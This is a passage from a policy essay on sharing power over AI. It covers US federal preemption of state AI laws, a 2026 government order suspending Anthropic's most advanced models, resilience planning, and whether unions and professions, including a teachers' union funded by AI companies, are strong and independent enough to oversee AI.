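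The two proposals overlap more than the title of Komaitis's essay suggests. The Finnish and Norwegian call also asks for expertise in every region, and Komaitis wants the institutes accredited, which someone would have to do. Elements of both proposals came up at a United Nations summit in Barbados on 23 November. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight and reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give more countries some computing power. One year is very little time compared with the trade talks, and allAfrica (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

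### Washington and the states

Americans are having a version of this argument about state laws. A developer that sells a model nationally has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois, so their laws on frontier models work like the three reviewers. A lax state does not weaken a strict state's law unless the developer is willing to give up the strict state's customers. Additional state laws should therefore make people safer, but they also add obstruction and paperwork.

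Opponents of these laws want preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Several senators who favoured some form of preemption joined the majority after a compromise collapsed, so opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests.

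President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and hold back some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, though federal statutes can, as can agencies to which Congress has given that power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has fought every federal attempt at preemption since that order.

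The most serious proposal so far is the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, which would also make large developers hire licensed verifiers. The draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would for three years displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about how people use or deploy one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk that covers, among other things, the security of their weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could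 help enforce the rules.

The line between development and use roughly matches how far the effects spread. A fault from training is present in every state where the model is used, whereas a school's rules for an AI tutor affect its own pupils. But a law about use can also affect training. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in children, a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state is regulating development.

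Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the present floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The example of the two communities and their voice-cloning rules supports him, because a common minimum that the stricter community could exceed worked better there than one rule for both. The best argument against him is that a federal centre could afford specialists that Illinois cannot, and one good set of rules might protect people better than several mediocre ones. People who accept this argument could still let states go further.

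The three-year limit is the draft's most attractive feature from the standpoint of subsidiarity, because powers moved to a higher level of government tend to stay there. But Congress could extend the limit, and three years is a long time when free models trail the best ones by months. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan and two other Democrats had put their names to it.

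Congress had enacted no such law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep varying but thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and drive them out. There is little good evidence on what the frontier laws cost, but the companies they cover are large enough that a heavy burden is unlikely. If complying with several state laws took ten extra employees at $500,000 each, the $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. States have also limited the differences between their laws. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she negotiated changes that brought it close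 to California's. In 2024 OpenAI warned that an earlier California bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. California passed a narrower law a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

Companies more often respond by holding a product back. In 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer privacy information and an age check. In 2024 Meta declined to release an image-interpreting model in the European Union, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. Italians gained some protection from the interruption, while Meta's decision only left Europeans without a model some of them wanted.

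Compliance costs probably matter more for small companies and for laws about how AI is used. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification up to €7,500 more. A start-up that sells hiring software in fifty states might have to pay part of that cost many times. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would keep state laws about use and displace the ones that fall mainly on the companies best able to pay.

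### When the centre makes the mistake

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and notes that it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Amazon's cloud business, which also sold access to them, said Anthropic had asked it to do the same in all regions.

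The legal basis for the US order was national security export controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government gave Anthropic no details of its concern. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood officials to believe someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the department never explained the controls.

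The order may have been justified, since officials sometimes have good reasons that they cannot publish, as the cryptography findings show. But nobody who lost access to the models could tell whether the order was a sound decision, a mistake, or a move in a quarrel. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) describes it as an escalation in Anthropic's showdown with the Trump administration.

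Central control has a drawback that the calculation about ten exits leaves out. If a single regulator for ten countries wrongly blocks a model, all ten lose it instead of one. A hospital that had built its triage on Fable 5 would have learned of the order on a Friday night and been without the tool on Saturday. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected. For a hospital outside the United States, the higher body was also a foreign government that owed it no vote or hearing.

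Companies and governments that want to bend the rules can also capture one rule-making body more easily than several. As an example, Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They add that many parallel bodies can also favour the powerful, who can afford to send people to all of them. To guard against capture, a central body needs outsiders who can see and contest its decisions, and secrecy makes that difficult.

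Some safeguards would have helped in June even if the evidence had to stay secret. An order could lapse after ten days unless a judge with access to the evidence renewed it, and hospitals could get notice or a temporary exemption. The United States already has a court that reviews secret evidence when the government requests foreign intelligence surveillance. It usually hears only the government's side and approves nearly every request, so a court for AI models would need a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the people who lose access.

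### Preparing for failure

Both kinds of oversight will sometimes fail, so a third approach is to limit the damage when they do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping such models scarce or training them to behave well. They argue that resilience, which they call the most neglected of these defences, must become central. In their view, people and organisations change more slowly than AI, which leaves time to prepare. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside and those who treat these institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology to them.

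*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that confining powerful models to a few companies can make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. The June order illustrates this fragility, though a government caused the trouble and the models themselves kept working.

Much of the work of building resilience suits the bodies closest to it. A hospital can practise ranking patients without software, a bank can replace its old cryptography, and clinic staff can report an unusual cluster of infections. Larger bodies would pay for what small ones cannot afford, as subsidiarity requires. Governments have been slow to do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses why they have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and sets out measures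 that would not require restricting what companies may release.

In the earlier example, a dangerous model gets out 40% of the time when there are ten separate exits. If preparation cut the damage by three quarters, the expected damage would fall to 10% of the full amount. A single good regulator would reduce it to 5% without preparation and 1.25% with it. In this example, coordination reduces the damage more than resilience does, and the two together work much better than either alone.

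Cutting the damage by three quarters is far more plausible for some dangers than for others. Organisations can replace weak software, if slowly. In the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A worse pathogen could kill a great many people in that time, however well a town had prepared. Preparation also has spillovers. A clinic that puts off updating its computers saves money, but it leaves part of the risk to the hospitals it exchanges records with, because attackers can use the clinic's computers to reach them.

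## Are mediating institutions strong and fair enough to hold this power?

Almost every proposal for sharing power over AI, including preparing for a failure, depends on organisations that people belong to and trust. Critics doubt that unions, professions and churches can still fill this role, and some fear what these bodies would do with more power.

### Fewer members, less trust

The best-known evidence of decline in mediating institutions comes from *Bowling Alone* (1995), an essay by the American political scientist Robert Putnam. He reported that parent-teacher associations had shrunk from more than 12 million members in 1964 to about 7 million, and that league bowling had fallen by 40% between 1980 and 1993, although more people were bowling. Putnam thought Americans were losing social capital, the networks and habits of mutual help that make it easier for people to act together.

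Most later American figures point the same way. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau, the General Social Survey and Gallup.

| Share of Americans | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who belong to a union | 20.1% (1983) | 9.9% (2024) |
| Adults who belong to a church, synagogue or mosque | 70% (1999) | 47% (2020) |
| Adults with strong confidence in organised religion | 68% (1975) | 36% (2025) |
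| Adults with strong confidence in higher education | 57% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| Adults who think most people can be trusted | 46% (1972) | 34% (2018) |
| People who volunteered through an organisation in the past year | 30.0% (2019) | 28.3% (2023) |

The trend has exceptions. Volunteering dropped to 23.2% during the pandemic, then recovered most of the loss. The sociologist Pamela Paxton (1999) found that between 1975 and 1994 Americans came to trust one another less but did not generally leave associations. In Germany, the share of people who volunteer rose from about 31% in 1999 to about 40% in 2019.

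Theda Skocpol, in *Diminished Democracy* (2003), argued that American groups had changed more than disappeared. Federations with local chapters gave way to professionally run organisations whose members do little beyond sending a cheque. These groups can hire an AI expert and lobby a legislature, but they don't learn much from their members about how a tool performs at work, and that knowledge is a large part of the case for involving these groups.

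The weakness of mediating institutions is a serious objection under subsidiarity, because a body that can't do a job loses its claim to that job unless a larger body first helps it. But this weakness doesn't show that AI companies have a better claim. In 2025, only about a quarter of Americans had strong confidence in large technology companies, and about 10% had it in Congress.

### Does AI weaken them further?

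Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine or journalism, which hospitals and newspapers put into practice. They think AI erodes these norms in several ways. Staff who hand work to a machine lose their skills and stop passing them on. Choices that people used to argue over are built into software, so nobody has an occasion to object or change the rule. People who turn to chatbots for advice or company also get less practice dealing with one another.

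On this account, even accurate AI does damage, because it makes the people around it less skilled and less valued. A nurse who has followed a good triage ranking for five years may no longer be able to teach a new nurse to work without it.

The paper is mostly theory, and its most striking figures come from a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that makes more work for whoever receives it. Half of the recipients came to see the sender as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. Careless use of AI therefore probably harms trust among colleagues, but the survey doesn't show that any association lost members or authority. The evidence on isolation is also hard to interpret. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

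The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay from a centre-right think tank in Brussels, raises the concern that AI will bypass associations such as families, schools, churches and local newspapers, where young people have long learned to judge and take part. Digital platforms now deal with each person directly. The concern seems plausible for a teenager who takes a moral problem to a chatbot instead of a parent or priest. But the essay offers no data, and social media began bypassing these associations long before chatbots did.

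Online communities provide a better test. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that stronger social ties had protected them. If they are right, AI threatens services that mainly provide information, such as a professional body's helpline, more than groups held together by social ties, such as a parish choir.

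Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, in a reply he drafted with help from Anthropic's Claude. Someone who can't afford a lawyer often has to choose between a flawed chatbot and no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online law journal Jotwell, adds that people had stopped respecting institutional roles and rules well before AI, and thinks AI may be speeding up the decline.

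AI might make some institutions more valuable. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that machines now produce competent-looking judgment at almost no cost, so legitimacy has become one of the scarce things. Courts, journals and licensing bodies have to compete with AI at judging, but they can offer a person who is accountable for the decision, though this advantage is worth little if the public no longer trusts the institution.

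### The teachers' union and its funders

An association that can't afford its own AI expertise may accept it from the companies it ought to watch. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest US teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction that would train 400,000 educators over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000, for a total of $23 million (Gecker, 2025, *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*).

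The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) negotiated sensible safeguards. Educators design and lead the training, sessions use several companies' tools, and the union owns the materials. The AFT also states in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) that it endorses no company and that members help shape the curriculum. The larger National Education Association took $325,000 from Microsoft on similar terms.

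These rules limit what the companies can do inside the academy, but the academy still needs their money. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, told Gecker. Yet $4.6 million a year is about $2.56 for each of the 1.8 million members the AFT reported at the launch. The union could probably have raised that itself, without owing its suppliers anything.

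Donations can influence non-profits even when donors give no instructions. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) studied comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' did. The money may have helped groups that already agreed with the donor instead of changing anyone's mind, but officials would have heard more of the donor's view either way. In December 2025, OpenAI's foundation awarded about $40 million to 208 American non-profits. It attached no conditions on how they spent the money, which removes the most obvious form of control, but a charity that hopes for a second grant may still be careful not to offend the donor.

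The AFT has not behaved like a captured union so far. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that in May the union called for a tax on large technology companies, a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils, and teacher training developed by the federal government independently of AI developers. Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise to stay out of the curriculum, but had been slower to accept the academy's privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products.

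*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes a legally binding, 30-page agreement that Microsoft signed with the academy in September. The company may not train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, apart from specific safety-related data. It may not offer pupils companion chatbots, and it must report data breaches within 72 hours. Schools get notice of new features and can take their data to another supplier, terms that are hard for a single school to win by itself. Anthropic signed an agreement in November that applies automatically to school districts already using its tool for teachers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic*, 2026).

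In *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a far-left polemic on the World Socialist Web Site, Renae Cassimeda complains that the union's members never voted on the Microsoft deal, that it leaves out general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365, and that it expires after two years. The strongest objection is that only the academy signed for the schools' side. If Microsoft broke the agreement, the academy might have to sue the company that provides more than half of its budget. A school district with the same terms in its own contract could sue instead.

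The agreement also lets Microsoft improve its products with data about how pupils use its tools, provided it has removed their identities. Sparks points out that AI models can often be used to identify the people such data describe.

Universities face a similar choice between buying tools and building them. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million to give ChatGPT to some 460,000 students. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that universities could end up training people to use proprietary systems whose results they can neither fully examine nor reproduce. Hartzog and Silbey recall that when commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that they trained students on the companies' platforms, some schools built free public databases of the law instead. Training a language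 model costs far more than publishing court decisions, but universities could follow this example by developing shared tests and smaller models.

### Power over members and outsiders

A strong and independent association may still treat people badly. The political theorist Jacob Levy argues in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2015) that liberals have two reasonable fears they can't fully reconcile. Pluralists fear the state and value churches, guilds and cities as a defence against it. Rationalists fear what such groups do to the people inside them, and look to the state for protection. Levy thinks both dangers are real, so no general formula can settle how far a state should intervene.

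Suppose a religious school installs software that reads pupils' conversations with its AI tutor and tells the head teacher if any pupils express doubts about the faith. A pluralist could see a community passing on its beliefs, as its members want, while a rationalist would see a sixteen-year-old who can't ask a question in private. The usual compromise is to let the group run itself as long as members can leave. But the pupil can't leave without her parents' agreement, and the philosopher Susan Moller Okin pointed out that those a group treats worst often have the least money, schooling and outside contacts to help them leave.

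Economists have estimated how much professions can harm outsiders through licensing. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared American states that require a licence for an occupation with states that don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment in the occupation by about 29%, and that the losses outweighed any gains in quality for consumers. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), who compared places on either side of state borders, found that licensing reduced the number of workers by 17% to 27%.

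These estimates are weak evidence about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. For dangerous work, the benefits of licensing can outweigh its drawbacks. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that early American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by around 7%.

AI makes the problem worse because software could do some of the work that licences reserve for people. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids companies from offering AI therapy and lets licensed therapists use AI mainly for supporting tasks. Legislators had a good reason to act, since lawsuits allege that chatbots have encouraged suicide. But the law also protects therapists from cheap competition, and as Perlman would point out, patients who can't find or afford a therapist may get no help at all. A fairer rule might let the profession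 design the test for therapy tools, but let a body with no stake in therapists' incomes decide whether a tool that passes may treat patients.

### When governments organised the professions

In *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI recommended "orders" that would join the employers and workers of each industry or profession in one self-governing body, so that they cooperated instead of fighting as classes. He wanted people to be free to join associations within these orders. He also mentioned, in guarded language, the fear that Mussolini's official syndicates were replacing free activity with the state.

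Engelbert Dollfuss, the Austrian chancellor, claimed the encyclical's authority anyway. He had ruled without parliament since March 1933, and after a brief civil war in February 1934 his government banned the Social Democrats and their unions. The constitution of May 1934 promised seven occupational orders. By the time Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the government had set up only two, for agriculture and for public servants. It had also chosen the leaders of the only legal union federation.

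In Portugal, António Salazar's labour statute of 1933 outlawed strikes and replaced independent unions with national syndicates whose leaders needed government approval. The corporations meant to complete the system did not appear until the late 1950s, and the regime fell in 1974. Both countries imposed controls immediately but introduced self-government late or never. An official council of AI users or auditors would face a milder version of this risk if a ministry could choose its leaders or withdraw its recognition.

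Democracies have also given associations public power. Wolfgang Streeck and Philippe Schmitter analysed this practice in *Private Interest Government* (1985), treating associations as a source of social order alongside community, market and state. The state offers an association privileges, such as compulsory membership or the sole right to speak for its trade. In return, the association makes its members serve a public aim, often more cheaply than officials could because it knows its members. The association complies because the state threatens to regulate directly if it doesn't.

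The association's leaders then have to satisfy both their members and the government. If they give the members too much, the association becomes a cartel, and if they give the government too much, it becomes a branch of the civil service. The teachers' agreements lack the government's half of this bargain because the unions negotiated "in the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules", as AFT (2026) put it. Microsoft could therefore let its agreement lapse without facing a stricter law. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the unions in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026) but thought Congress and the states should have acted first.

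### Support without absorption

Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers, in *Associations and Democracy* (1995), reply that the strength and fairness of associations depend heavily on law and policy. A government can use taxes, subsidies and legal powers to help unrepresented people organise and to make leaders answer to their members.

Sweden provides some evidence that policy has this effect. Unions there run most of the state-subsidised unemployment insurance funds, which gives workers a reason to join. After the government sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, union membership fell from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008. The drop suggests that government policy can weaken associations as well as strengthen them.

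The British political theorist Paul Hirst tried to limit that power in *Associative Democracy* (1994) by tying public money to people's choices. Voluntary associations would run services such as schools and health care, and the government would fund each according to its membership. Members could leave and take their share of the funding with them, so the government would not decide which associations grew. Public inspectors would enforce minimum standards.

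Hirst's scheme could have paid for the teachers' academy. The academy's budget works out at $57.50 for each of the 400,000 educators it hopes to train. A state could raise that sum through a levy on companies that sell AI to schools, and let each teacher spend it on training from a union, a university or a subject association. The companies would still pay, but they could not choose who received the money or threaten to withdraw it. Courses would have to admit teachers outside the union, and an independent body would hear complaints from teachers, parents and pupils.

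Exit would work well for the teachers but badly for the pupils, who can't easily change schools and so would depend on the outside appeal. Hirst's plan would also do little for people who are unlikely to organise, such as patients ranked by a triage tool.

Austria has another way to keep associations independent of companies. A levy of 0.5% of wages funds its Chambers of Labour, which advise employees and lobby for them, so a chamber can hire someone to examine a company's AI system without asking the company for a grant. Most employees have to belong and can't withdraw, which Hirst would dislike, but they elect the chambers' assemblies.

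No AI law of 2025 or 2026 in the European Union or the United States seems to combine independent funding, open membership, a right to leave and a right of appeal to an outside body. The closest is probably the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which lets representatives of delivery riders and similar workers call in an expert on the software that manages them. The company must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 such workers in the country. This gives a small representative body expertise that neither the company nor a ministry controls, but it doesn't help a rider whose representatives ignore her.

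California's scheme for private verifiers licenses expert bodies that have no members to answer to. The AFT has asked for federal training independent of AI developers. That training would free teachers from one funder, but Congress has not acted on the request, and a union that relied on Washington for its training could lose it after the next election.
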